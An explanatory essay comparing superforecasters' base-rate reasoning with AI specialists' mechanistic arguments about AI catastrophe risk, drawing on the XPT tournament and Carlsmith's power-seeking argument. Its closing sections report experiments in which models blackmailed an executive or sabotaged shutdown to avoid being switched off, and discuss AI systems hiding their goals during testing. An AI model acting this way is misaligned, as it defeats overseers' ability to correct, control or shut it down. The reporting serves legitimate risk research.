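# Base rates or mechanisms: does professional identity divide superforecasters and AI specialists?

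## The two groups and what they disagree about

Superforecasters, who are good at forecasting world events, and specialists in artificial intelligence (AI) give very different estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe this century. Much of the evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), run in 2022 by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people forecast. The median AI specialist in the tournament put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, while the median superforecaster put it at about 2%. Both groups had months to argue and could win cash prizes for good arguments, but neither changed the other's estimates much.

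A superforecaster is a generalist whose forecasts ranked among the most accurate in large forecasting tournaments, originally those of the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped lead. Ezra Karger, an economist and research director at FRI who helped run the XPT, described the selection in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris 2024). The superforecasters had spent a year or two answering geopolitical questions with near deadlines, such as who would win a foreign election, what the price of gold would be, or whether a certain country would see protests. Karger said research supports the view that people who do well on such questions continue to do well.

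That record covers short horizons, as the organisers acknowledged in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. It also covers mostly middling probabilities. Karger noted that most of what researchers know about forecasting comes from questions whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%. Forecasts of rare events are much harder to score. If one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it one in a million, and it does not happen, the outcome is barely any evidence of who was more accurate. Human extinction by 2100 is distant and may be improbable, so a superforecaster's record on elections is only indirect evidence of skill at forecasting it.

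The AI specialists came from a wider pool of experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other dangers. FRI looked for people who published in their field, or who worked in industry and had a strong record on its frontier topics. The label "AI specialist" therefore covers both people who build AI systems and people who study the dangers of those systems, and the two jobs may lead to different opinions.

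Neither group was a random sample. Karger suspected that some of the most worried experts had stayed away because they preferred to spend the time reducing the risks. Three superforecasters told him they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong. Both kinds of absence would make the gap between the groups smaller in the tournament than outside it, though Karger was somewhat reassured that the experts' estimates were close to those in earlier surveys.

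### Inside view and outside view

Superforecasters tend to start from how often things of a given kind have happened, while specialists who worry about AI tend to start from how AI systems work. The vocabulary for this difference long predates the argument about AI. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, distinguished two kinds of information that a forecaster can use. A publisher guessing the sales of a new novel knows its author, style and plot, which they called singular information. The publisher also knows how novels in general sell, which they called distributional information. Kahneman and Tversky thought that people lean far too heavily on singular information.

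Their main example was planning. A building goes up on time only if no delivery is late, no strike breaks out and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but many are possible. With ten independent hazards of 5% each, the chance that at least one occurs is about 40%. Planners who work through the parts of the plan tend to miss this combined risk, which they could account for by asking how long such buildings usually take, without having to name the mishap.

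Kahneman and his colleague Dan Lovallo later gave the two approaches the names still used today, the inside view and the outside view. Lovallo recalls in McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’* that this was in about 1993. An inside-view forecast is based on the particulars of the case and the causes at work in it, while an outside-view forecast is based on how similar cases turned out.

The story that made the distinction famous appears in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993). In 1976 Kahneman belonged to a team in Israel that was writing a high-school curriculum on judgement and decision making. After about a year of seemingly good progress, he asked everyone to write down how many more months a complete draft would take. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's expert on curriculum development how other teams had fared from the same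 stage. The expert said that about 40% had given up and that, as far as he could recall, the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated this team as slightly below average, if anything. The team dropped the subject, carried on, and finished about eight years later.

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, a later retelling, Kahneman called the accuracy of the forecast a fluke, since one project cannot validate a method. He was more careful than most people, who tell the story as a victory for the outside view. More important here, the statistics came from the specialist, Seymour Fox, then dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education. Fox knew the record of past teams but did not use it until someone asked. Specialists can therefore contribute to the outside view, and a good one may depend on someone who knows the field well enough to remember the failures.

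An everyday example shows how the remaining terms fit together. A commuter wonders whether tomorrow's 8:10 train will be late. She looks at the last hundred weekday runs of the 8:10, which are her reference class, the set of past cases to which she compares the new one. Fifteen were late, so the base rate, or how often the outcome occurred in the reference class, is 15%. If she then hears that a signal on the line has failed, she has inside-view information and should raise her estimate. Suppose she wonders instead whether the line will still exist in twenty years. She has no hundred past cases to count, but she may well assume that it will, because it exists now and most things carry on. This is a status-quo prior, a starting assumption that things will mostly go on as they are. People often use status-quo priors together with base rates, but can hold one without counting anything.

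Choosing the reference class takes judgement. The commuter could have counted only Mondays, or only winter mornings, and got a different number. Kahneman and Tversky saw the same difficulty with books. The class of all hardback novels is large but mixed, and narrowing it to a single author's books makes the comparison closer but leaves fewer cases.

Nor did they want forecasters to throw the inside view away. They proposed a way to combine the two, and its arithmetic is simple. Suppose that books of a certain kind sell 4,000 copies on average, and that an editor's hunch about a manuscript is 12,000. Ask the editor how often he could look at two manuscripts and pick the one that will sell more. If he says 80% of the time, double that and subtract one:

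2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6

This is a rough measure of how well his hunches predict sales. The corrected forecast starts at the average and moves 0.6 of the way towards the hunch:

4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800

An editor who picks correctly half the time, which is no better than chance, gets a factor of zero and should forecast 4,000 for every book, while an editor who is never wrong should keep his forecast of 12,000.

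Most of the dispute about AI fits into this calculation. Someone who puts little weight on arguments about how AI works uses a small factor. Someone who dislikes base rates thinks either that the factor is large or that the 4,000 is an average of the wrong books. A publisher can check the factor against past guesses about book sales, but there are no past guesses to check for AI catastrophes, and it is far from obvious which past events belong in the average.

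Kahneman and Tversky's remarks about such cases give some support to both AI specialists and superforecasters. In a passage that specialists can quote, they wrote that many problems are essentially unique, with little or no relevant distributional information, such as forecasting the demand for nuclear energy in 2000 or the date of a cure for leukaemia. They thought the expert has to rely on singular information alone in those problems. But a few pages later they supported the superforecasters' approach for another long-range question, England's share of the world market in a future transport technology. They suggested building a reference class from England's present share in many technologies and adjusting for the trend.

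### The tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants (80 superforecasters and 89 experts), according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Everyone answered questions about the largest risks, including those from AI, nuclear war and disease, for dates up to 2100. They also each got a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much money would be spent on the largest AI training run.

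Participants first forecast alone. They then revised their forecasts in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, FRI merged these into mixed teams, and finally it showed each team the other teams' forecasts. At every stage participants had to explain their forecasts in writing, and they wrote more than five million words.

The organisers wanted both accuracy and persuasion, but persuasion was easier to reward. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had helped them most, and FRI paid cash prizes to the winners. The outcome of a question about 2100 will come too late to hold forecasters accountable for their accuracy.

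FRI defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. The figures below are the final ones, as Karger gave them in the interview, except that he rounded the superforecasters' 2.13% to 2%.

| Question | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons cause human extinction by 2100 | 0.5% | 0.07% |
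| Natural events such as asteroids cause human extinction by 2100 | 0.004% | almost the same |
| Human extinction by 2100 from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| World economy grows more than 15% in some year before 2100 | 25% | 2–3% |
| Year in which advanced AI arrives | 2046 | 2060 |

(At one point in the interview Karger gives 6% and 1% as the figures for extinction by AI. Those are the figures for extinction from any cause.)

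The asteroid row is the most useful for the question of method. The two groups agreed almost exactly on it, and asteroids are the case with a usable base rate, because the Earth carries a long record of impacts. If specialists were simply more pessimistic about everything, or worse at handling small numbers, their asteroid estimates should have been higher too. But this is only one question, and few people's careers depend on the answer.

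The last two rows suggest that the groups disagreed mainly about what would follow advanced AI. Superforecasters expected it too, and their median date was only fourteen years later than the specialists'. According to FRI staff's summary of the written arguments, the more worried participants expected fast progress, doubted that engineers would align AI systems with human values, and thought people would use powerful systems anyway. The less worried expected progress to slow, had more confidence in the engineers, and thought regulation or collective restraint would keep the riskiest systems out of use. Expecting institutions to cope looks much like a status-quo prior, but someone could also reach that view by studying how institutions work.

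The direction of the gap between the two groups is a safer finding than its size, because the exact percentages may depend on how the question is asked. FRI also surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI was at first 2%, between those of the two groups. After the researchers showed them the known probabilities of some rare events, the median fell to one in 30 million. A follow-up that removed the lowest numbers from the list of answers showed that several people had just been picking the lowest one available. FRI had not tried this on superforecasters or specialists, so nobody knows how far their figures would move.

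### What four months of argument changed

The specialists and superforecasters mostly did not converge on good estimates, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounted when the results came out. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* recalls that the organisers had expected deliberation and argument to lead forecasters to update their forecasts in response to one another. The specialists had the knowledge and the superforecasters had the skill with probabilities, so together they should have converged on good estimates.

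Both groups lowered their forecasts of extinction by AI, the specialists from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the specialists' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. The superforecasters' small shift was away from the specialists. Karger put little weight even on the specialists' larger shift. News during those months may have caused it, and the usual test of statistical significance assumes that forecasts are independent, which teammates' forecasts are not.

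Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the results, conclude that neither side materially moved the other. They suggest that this stalemate is less puzzling if the participants were not ideal reasoners who update on evidence but ordinary people who look for evidence that confirms what they think, and who do so more freely when no result is due that could embarrass them. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

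The first finding is weak evidence of bias, because someone who sincerely expects the danger to arrive in the 2040s would forecast the same way. Misjudging what others think is stronger evidence. But both findings concern only the most worried participants, and leave open whether the superforecasters were protecting anything of their own. The short-run questions have not settled who was right about 2100 either, although participants, especially superforecasters, underestimated AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

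Karger remembered experts basing forecasts on *The Precipice*, a book in which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives his own estimates of the risks to humanity. Superforecasters would answer that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence, and the two sides would go back and forth without making progress. In 2023 FRI tried again with a smaller, more closely guided collaboration between people sceptical of AI risk and people concerned about it, and again saw little convergence.

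The superforecaster's answer to the expert may reflect professional identity. Superforecasters earned their name by being scored, and someone whose standing rests on a track record may find it hard to defer to a theorist who has none. Or the answer may be correct, because an untested opinion about an unprecedented event is weak evidence for anyone. The same two explanations could apply to a specialist who dismisses the safety record of past technologies. Deferring to that record might feel like giving up the expertise that makes the specialist worth asking, or past technologies might be too unlike AI to be of much use as evidence.

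Each group gives little weight to the other's kind of evidence, which can reflect loyalty to a professional method, a judgement of what the evidence is worth, or both. A person may stick to a method out of pride even when it is the right one for the problem. People may also trust a method too much on AI because it worked well on elections.

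## The forecasters' case for base rates and the status quo

Forecasters who start from base rates can cite experiments in which people learned the habit in under an hour and became more accurate, as well as many confident theories about the future that turned out wrong. Most of this evidence comes from questions about politics that resolved within months, so its value for forecasting AI depends on which past events a forecaster counts and on whether the method still works over decades.

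### How the method works

In September 2011, for example, during the tournament that produced the superforecasters, the Good Judgment Project asked its forecasters whether government forces would be involved in a deadly clash in the South or East China Sea before the end of the year. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, report that the best forecasters began at about 20%, roughly the share of past four-month periods with such a clash.

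To get a number like that, a forecaster first has to choose a reference class. Earlier four-month periods in the same seas are the obvious choice, but a careful forecaster also tries others, such as disputed waters elsewhere. If the base rates differ widely, her starting estimate is unreliable.

She then adjusts for the details of the case. Suppose that one country's coast guard starts arresting foreign fishermen, and that such arrests have been twice as common in periods that ended in a death as in periods that did not. This factor of two is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, and multiplying by two gives odds of 2 to 4, or a 33% chance. News of the arrests might be alarming enough to make her guess 70% if she didn't start from the base rate.

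If nothing happens, she lowers her forecast in small steps as the deadline approaches. An event with a 20% chance of happening in four months has about an 11% chance over two months (1 − √0.8) and about a 4% chance over the last twenty days. The best forecasters lowered their estimates gradually. On 11 December, twenty days before the deadline, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coastguard officer to death.

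Forecasters scored badly on this question, and trained teams did slightly worse than untrained people working alone. Their method could still be sound, because an event with a 4% chance should happen about one time in 25. Judging whether a method works requires results from many questions.

### The evidence that it works

Much of forecasters' distrust of big theories goes back to Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, describes how Tetlock spent almost twenty years asking experts to rate the likelihood of three possible outcomes of a political or economic event, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. Tetlock called experts who relied on one big theory hedgehogs and those who drew on many ideas foxes, an image he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. The foxes were more accurate,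 and the hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own fields.

Tetlock and three co-authors followed up some of the project's longest forecasts, and looked back on the book, in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that experts had struggled to outperform people from other fields, and had trouble beating a plain extrapolation of base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and the economy. But they rejected the popular summary of the book, that experts did no better than dart-throwing chimpanzees.

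The result about foxes is a reason to distrust anyone who relies on a single theory, but a fox can weigh several theories about how something works. An AI specialist who expects catastrophe because of one argument about machines' goals would be a hedgehog, and so would a forecaster who always predicted no change.

The Good Judgment Project's experiments are better evidence because the researchers assigned training at random. The project was one of five university groups competing in a tournament funded by a research agency of the US intelligence community. In the first year, some forecasters took a 45-minute lesson in probability, which taught them to look for reference classes, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Others took a lesson in building scenarios, and the rest had no lesson. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which squares the gap between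 forecast and outcome. In their version, 0 is perfect, 2 is the worst, and someone who always answers 50% to yes-or-no questions gets 0.5.

Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that people who took the probability lesson did 6% to 12% better than untrained people in each of the tournament's four years. In the second year, the average score was 0.39 without training and 0.34 with it (lower is better). The gain is modest but large for such a short lesson, and it lasted through tournament seasons of eight months or more.

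Chang and colleagues also studied comparison classes, their term for reference classes. In the fourth year, they asked trained forecasters to mark which of ten principles they had used in each written explanation. Forecasts marked as using a comparison class had an average error score of 0.17, the lowest for any principle. The average was 0.37 for trained forecasters who marked no principles and 0.49 for untrained forecasters. When the researchers tested all ten principles together, only comparison classes were associated with significantly better accuracy.

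This is the most direct evidence for the outside view, but it is only a correlation. Forecasters chose when to use a comparison class, and perhaps the better ones did so more often. Overall, forecasters ticked comparison classes for only 580 of 6,714 explanations, compared with 2,992 for searching for information.

The lesson in scenarios asked people to identify the main causes at work and to imagine the best and worst cases, which is much closer to the inside view. Mellers and colleagues found that it helped, though less than the lesson in probability. Chang and colleagues, who counted only people who had answered more than 30 questions, found no difference between the two lessons. The scenario lesson also warned against predicting too much change, so it was not a pure test of the inside view. Even so, the experiments show more clearly that training helps than that using base rates works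 better than thinking about causes.

It is also hard to say how much of the superforecasters' success came from base rates. They were the top 2% of the first year's forecasters, and the project put them in elite teams for the second. In the first week of a question their average score was 0.25, against 0.40 for trained members of ordinary teams, and in the last week it was 0.07 against 0.16. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) reported in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* that frequent updating predicted accuracy, as did cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness.

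### What base rates imply about extinction

Humans have never gone extinct, so the base rate is zero. Zero is a poor forecast, though, because things that have never happened sometimes do. An old remedy comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If an event has happened s times in n trials, Laplace's rule gives the chance that it will happen in the next trial as

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

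The formula amounts to adding two imaginary trials to the record, one in which the event happened and one in which it did not. It follows from assuming, before any trials, that every possible value of the underlying chance is equally likely. With no real trials, it gives a probability of one half, and the imaginary trials matter less as real ones accumulate.

Modern humans have existed for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries, and did not die out in any of them. The chance of extinction in the next century is therefore

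(0 + 1) / (3,000 + 2) = 1/3,002, or about 0.03%

The superforecasters in the XPT gave a median of 1% for extinction from any cause by 2100, which is thirty times higher. If they started from this record, they raised their estimate well above it to account for new dangers.

People who worry about AI can use the same rule with a different reference class. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the concerned participants in FRI's 2023 collaboration started from what has happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived. When humans arrived, for example, large mammals died out on most continents. To use invented counts, one person might list ten species that met a more capable competitor and find that six died out, while another might list a hundred major inventions and find that none ended humanity. The starting estimate therefore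 depends heavily on the reference class.

| Reference class | Cases | Extinctions | Chance by Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centuries of human existence | 3,000 | 0 | 0.03% |
| Major inventions | 100 | 0 | 1% |
| Species that met a more capable competitor | 10 | 6 | 58% |

The highest answer is more than 1,700 times the lowest, although every row uses the same formula. Any event belongs to many classes with different base rates, and probability theory has no rule for choosing among them. This is known as the reference-class problem.

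All three classes have obvious faults. Almost none of the 3,000 centuries had computers, so they are mainly evidence about natural dangers such as asteroids, on which specialists and superforecasters already agree. Hardly any past invention could make its own plans. In the species class, nobody designed humans to be useful to mammoths, whereas people design AI systems to be useful to people, and plenty of animals have done well alongside humans.

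A forecaster could try to avoid choosing between the reference classes by averaging them. With equal weights, the average is about 20%. With a weight of 1% on the species and the rest split evenly between the other two, it is about 1%. The weight on the species is roughly the chance that AI will come to stand to humans as humans stood to those animals. Estimating that chance requires some view of how AI systems work, so a forecaster cannot reach an answer by counting alone.

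The count of centuries has another weakness. Anyone alive to do the counting will find zero human extinctions, whether the danger in each century was tiny or large. Forecasters can partly get around this by looking at other species, whose extinction would not have prevented humans from counting. A typical mammal species lasts something like a million years, which implies an extinction rate of about 0.01% per century. This supports a low estimate of the natural risk but does not help estimate the risk from AI.

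Tetlock and colleagues ran into the reference-class problem on a question with a known answer. They listed 21 countries that might declare themselves nuclear powers in the 25 years after 1988, and three did (India, Pakistan and North Korea), a base rate of 14%. If they had counted all 200 or so countries, it would have been 1.5%. They left out countries like Iceland and Fiji because these were extremely unlikely to build a bomb, so even this base rate depended on knowing something about why countries build bombs.

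### Why forecasters expect things to go on as they are

Another reason for forecasters to distrust a reference class that implies upheaval is that many earlier predictions of upheaval failed. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Both men were eminent, and both had a theory of why the change was coming. Someone who had assumed that the next decade would be much like the last would have made a better forecast.

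But some experts have been just as wrong in the other direction. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as moonshine, twelve years before the first atomic bomb. Famous failures are also weak evidence of how often such predictions fail, since people may forget the ones that came true. A proper count would be difficult. *How feasible is long-range forecasting* quotes a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who looked at old forecasts for ten or more years ahead. He found it hard to learn much from them, because many were too vague to score and few came with a stated level of confidence.

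Slow adoption is a better argument, because it explains why upheaval takes time. Factories took about forty years after the first power stations to reorganise around electric motors. Businesses have to retrain people, replace equipment and satisfy regulators, however good the new technology is. Some sceptics in the 2023 collaboration similarly thought that a long tail of tasks would still need people, and that an AI system would need strong physical as well as cognitive abilities to do severe harm. This is reassuring about dangers that require AI to be in use everywhere, but less so about a system that a few people could misuse or one that acts without waiting for anyone to adopt it.

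The sceptics also doubted that theoretical arguments with many steps were useful for forecasting. Arithmetic gives this doubt some support, because an argument can sound convincing at every step and still probably be wrong. If each step is 80% likely given the ones before it, a five-step argument has only a 33% chance of holding, and a ten-step argument has an 11% chance.

Worried specialists can reply that this assumes catastrophe requires every step to go wrong. If there are several separate routes to catastrophe, and any one is enough, each additional route makes catastrophe more likely. The sceptics also did not reject all evidence about how AI behaves. Rosenberg and colleagues report that theory did not change the sceptics' minds, but that real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would have.

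### From months to decades

Perhaps the most serious objection to the forecasters' case is that their record comes from short-range questions. The questions in the Good Judgment Project's first two years stayed open for 102 days on average, and the longest for 418 days. A forecast made in 2022 about the year 2100 covers a period about 280 times as long as that average. Tetlock himself, in an article for companies called *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016), recommends not using the method for predictions that are either entirely straightforward or seemingly impossible. Many people would put human extinction by 2100 in the second category.

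Assuming that nothing will change also becomes riskier over long periods. If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, someone who predicts every year that it will not happen will usually be right. Over a century, however, the chance that it happens at least once is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

A forecaster can allow for this by compounding the yearly risk, but a few decades without a catastrophe is too short a record to tell whether that risk is 0.5% or 0.005%.

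The best evidence on longer periods comes from the 25-year forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues scored. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and well-educated people from other fields which countries would become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which national borders would change. The last forecasts came due in 2022.

The specialists' error on nuclear weapons was about 40% lower than the generalists'. They even beat a formula that used the true base rate for the whole period, which nobody could have known in advance. Their warnings were also more reliable. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists. But the specialists had no advantage on borders.

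The samples were small, with only four nuclear specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997, and the generalists were not superforecasters. Tetlock and colleagues also admit that they chose slow-changing subjects to give long-range forecasters a fair chance, and that the period was calm. Forecasters who give disasters low probabilities score well in calm periods. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat by 2022 at 11%, against 18% for everyone else, and they scored better because it did not happen. If it had, they would have scored worse. Superforecasters who give AI catastrophe a lower probability than specialists do will likewise score better on that question unless the catastrophe happens.

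Forecasters can cite the results on borders, where specialist knowledge did not improve forecasts, and specialists can cite those on nuclear weapons, where it beat the base rate over 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the results differ because the engineering of a bomb follows from well-understood science and the politics of borders does not. If so, how far a forecaster should move from the base rate on AI depends on whether specialists understand advanced AI as well as engineers understand centrifuges, or only as well as political scientists understand secession.

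## The specialists' case for arguments about how AI works

Specialists who worry about AI think the record of past technologies is a poor guide to it, because none of them could pursue goals or improve itself. They reason instead from how people build and train AI systems. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out one such argument in six steps, gave each a probability, and arrived at about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10%. Experiments now give some support to his claims about how AI systems behave, but the later steps, from misbehaviour to catastrophe, still rest mostly on judgement.

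Many AI specialists do not share the worry. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) points out that most AI researchers do not work on safety, and argues that knowing how to build a system is different from knowing how it might go wrong. A sceptic could answer that people who choose to work on safety were probably worried before they started.

### Why worried specialists distrust base rates

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts plane crashes and reactor meltdowns with an AI system that has goals and plans how to reach them. A crash or meltdown may do terrible damage, but nothing is working to make it worse or to resist the cleanup. Such an AI system might copy itself, hide what it was doing or interfere with attempts to switch it off, and the safety record of planes and reactors contains no cases like this.

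AI could also speed up its own development by doing AI research, so data about today's systems may be out of date by the time the danger arrives. The blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that estimate would apply only to current AI.

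Forecasters can look for a broader reference class, but then they face the reference-class problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that advanced AI could kill everyone, called the resulting arguments "reference class tennis". Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, gave three examples:

| Reference class | What it implies about advanced AI |
|---|---|
| Beliefs that a new world is coming, good or evil | Nothing much will happen, since such beliefs have supposedly never come true |
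| Jumps in the speed of growth (animal brains, humans, farming, industry) | The economy will start doubling every week or two |
| The origin of life and the start of human design | A change so large that expecting continuity would look absurd |

Another writer on the same website had proposed the class of failed prophecies, and the economist Robin Hanson had proposed the class of jumps in growth. Yudkowsky made up the last class to show that he could propose one too. An outside view, which starts from past cases, need not favour the status quo. Hanson took one and predicted faster economic growth than most people who worry about AI do.

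### Yudkowsky's dispute with Hanson

Yudkowsky and Hanson began arguing about AI in late 2008, mainly over whether a single system could improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* records that they also debated this in person in June 2011. Yudkowsky's 2010 post was about method. He thought people were using the outside view to declare an argument over. The phrase "outside view" has since acquired several meanings.

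He accepted that the outside view works well in some experiments. In one, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. Researchers had also asked them when they usually finished similar work, and the students said one day before the deadline. They would have made better forecasts by using that answer and ignoring their plans.

Yudkowsky explained why this method works for essays. Researchers have many past essays, the new one is about as similar to them as they are to each other, and much the same causes affect each one. Predicting the next is like drawing another ball from a barrel after seeing dozens. Hanson, by contrast, had four jumps in growth, spread over hundreds of millions of years and with very different causes. Success with essays is little evidence that the method works on those jumps, and even less that forecasters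 should ignore arguments about how AI works.

Hanson replied in the comments that this was unfair. He had spent more time on Yudkowsky's arguments than most people had, and had offered much more than one extrapolation. He also denied that there were two separate methods. In his view, all forecasters describe the world with abstractions, and what matters is how well grounded those are. Outside views tend to use surface features that have proved useful before, while inside views use hidden features and longer chains of inference. Yudkowsky relied on "intelligence" and "self-improving", so Hanson asked him what those words left out and how well they had worked in other people's predictions.

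Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson did not usually try to end the conversation, but asked how anyone was supposed to continue it once Hanson had declared his own abstractions closer to the surface. Yudkowsky suggested listing the events without their labels, and thought the invention of farming would then seem to have little bearing on self-improving AI.

Yudkowsky was right that evidence from essays does not show when to stop thinking about AI. But Hanson's question is harder to answer, because rejecting a weak reference class does not make a causal theory reliable. Yudkowsky claimed only that causal reasoning could support weak, vague predictions. Deriving a probability from those predictions requires a more explicit argument, such as Carlsmith's.

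### Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith wrote his report while working for Open Philanthropy. He considered AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, persuasion or military strategy. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also understand reasonably well how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

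Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The last column multiplies the probabilities so far.

| By 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
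| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith defined an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be, which need not involve extinction. His definition and deadline both differ from the XPT's, so his 5% cannot be compared directly with the specialists' 3% for extinction by AI.

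Carlsmith put incentives at 80% because companies would pay for a system that could run a factory or manage a scientific project, and such work seems to require planning. The other 20% is for the possibility that collections of narrow tools would do the work instead.

The premise about building safe systems relies on two ideas about how goals work. The first is **instrumental convergence**, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same means of achieving them. A system with almost any long-term goal will do better at it if it has more money and computing power and nobody switches it off, so nobody has to program it to seek power. OpenAI trained AI players at hide and seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded them only for hiding or finding, but they learned to seize the blocks and ramps because these helped them win.

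Carlsmith answered the objection that most people do not devote their lives to gaining power by arguing that power is usually hard for them to get. Few people will spend decades trying to start a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. He conceded that training might teach AI systems never to consider plans that involve seizing power, even when their goals are flawed. He thought this would be hard to achieve, but he also named instrumental convergence as one of the parts of his reasoning most likely to mislead.

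Instrumental convergence makes a system dangerous only if its goals are wrong, and **goal misgeneralization** is one way they could be. A system learns a goal that produces the right behaviour in training but the wrong behaviour elsewhere. Carlsmith, who did not use the term, gave the example of an AI system trained to leave mazes. If a green arrow marks the exit of every training maze, the system may learn to look for green arrows, even though its designers correctly rewarded it for leaving the maze. It would then fail in a maze where the arrow is not at the exit.

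They can also reward the wrong thing. One system in a boat-racing game earned points for hitting green blocks along the course, so it went round in circles hitting the same blocks. Greater intelligence does not obviously solve either problem. A more capable system would better understand what its designers wanted, but even with perfect understanding it could still pursue something else.

An AI system might also have a reason to hide its real goal. If it is trying to get deployed, it should behave well during testing, whatever that goal is. Suppose that 99% of safe systems pass a test, and that 90% of unsafe ones also pass because they can detect the test. A safe system is then only 1.1 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one, so a long record of good behaviour in such tests would be weak evidence of safety.

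Carlsmith still gave this premise a probability of only 40%, because engineers might train out most power-seeking and ordinary testing should catch many problems. In the next two premises, he allowed for people responding to accidents. He thought people might well contain a trillion-dollar disaster, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, before it became permanent.

Carlsmith described his numbers as unstable. Using low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, though he left the six original figures in the report. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, from November 2025, he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits. This estimate has no deadline and is not limited to power-seeking, so it may not be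 a further increase. But he wrote that he had become more pessimistic after a year of working on the most promising plan for making superintelligent AI safe, which depended on either getting lucky or getting weaker AI systems to solve the problem.

### Experiments on real models

When Carlsmith wrote his report, the examples came from games and simple simulations. By 2025, researchers could test whether language models already in use behaved similarly.

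In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported an experiment in which AI models managed email at an invented company. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and other companies' models also did so at high rates. The researchers had deliberately left few other ways to avoid the shutdown, and they knew of no such case in real use. In a variant where the researchers asked Claude to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test.

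Instrumental convergence predicts this behaviour, but the model may also have been continuing a story that seemed to call for blackmail. A dispute over another experiment shows how much wording can matter. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave OpenAI's o3 a set of maths problems and warned it that the computer might shut down before it finished. The model sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100. Researchers at Google DeepMind then stated explicitly that the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, and the sabotage stopped. The sabotage may therefore have come from conflicting instructions rather than a goal of self-preservation.

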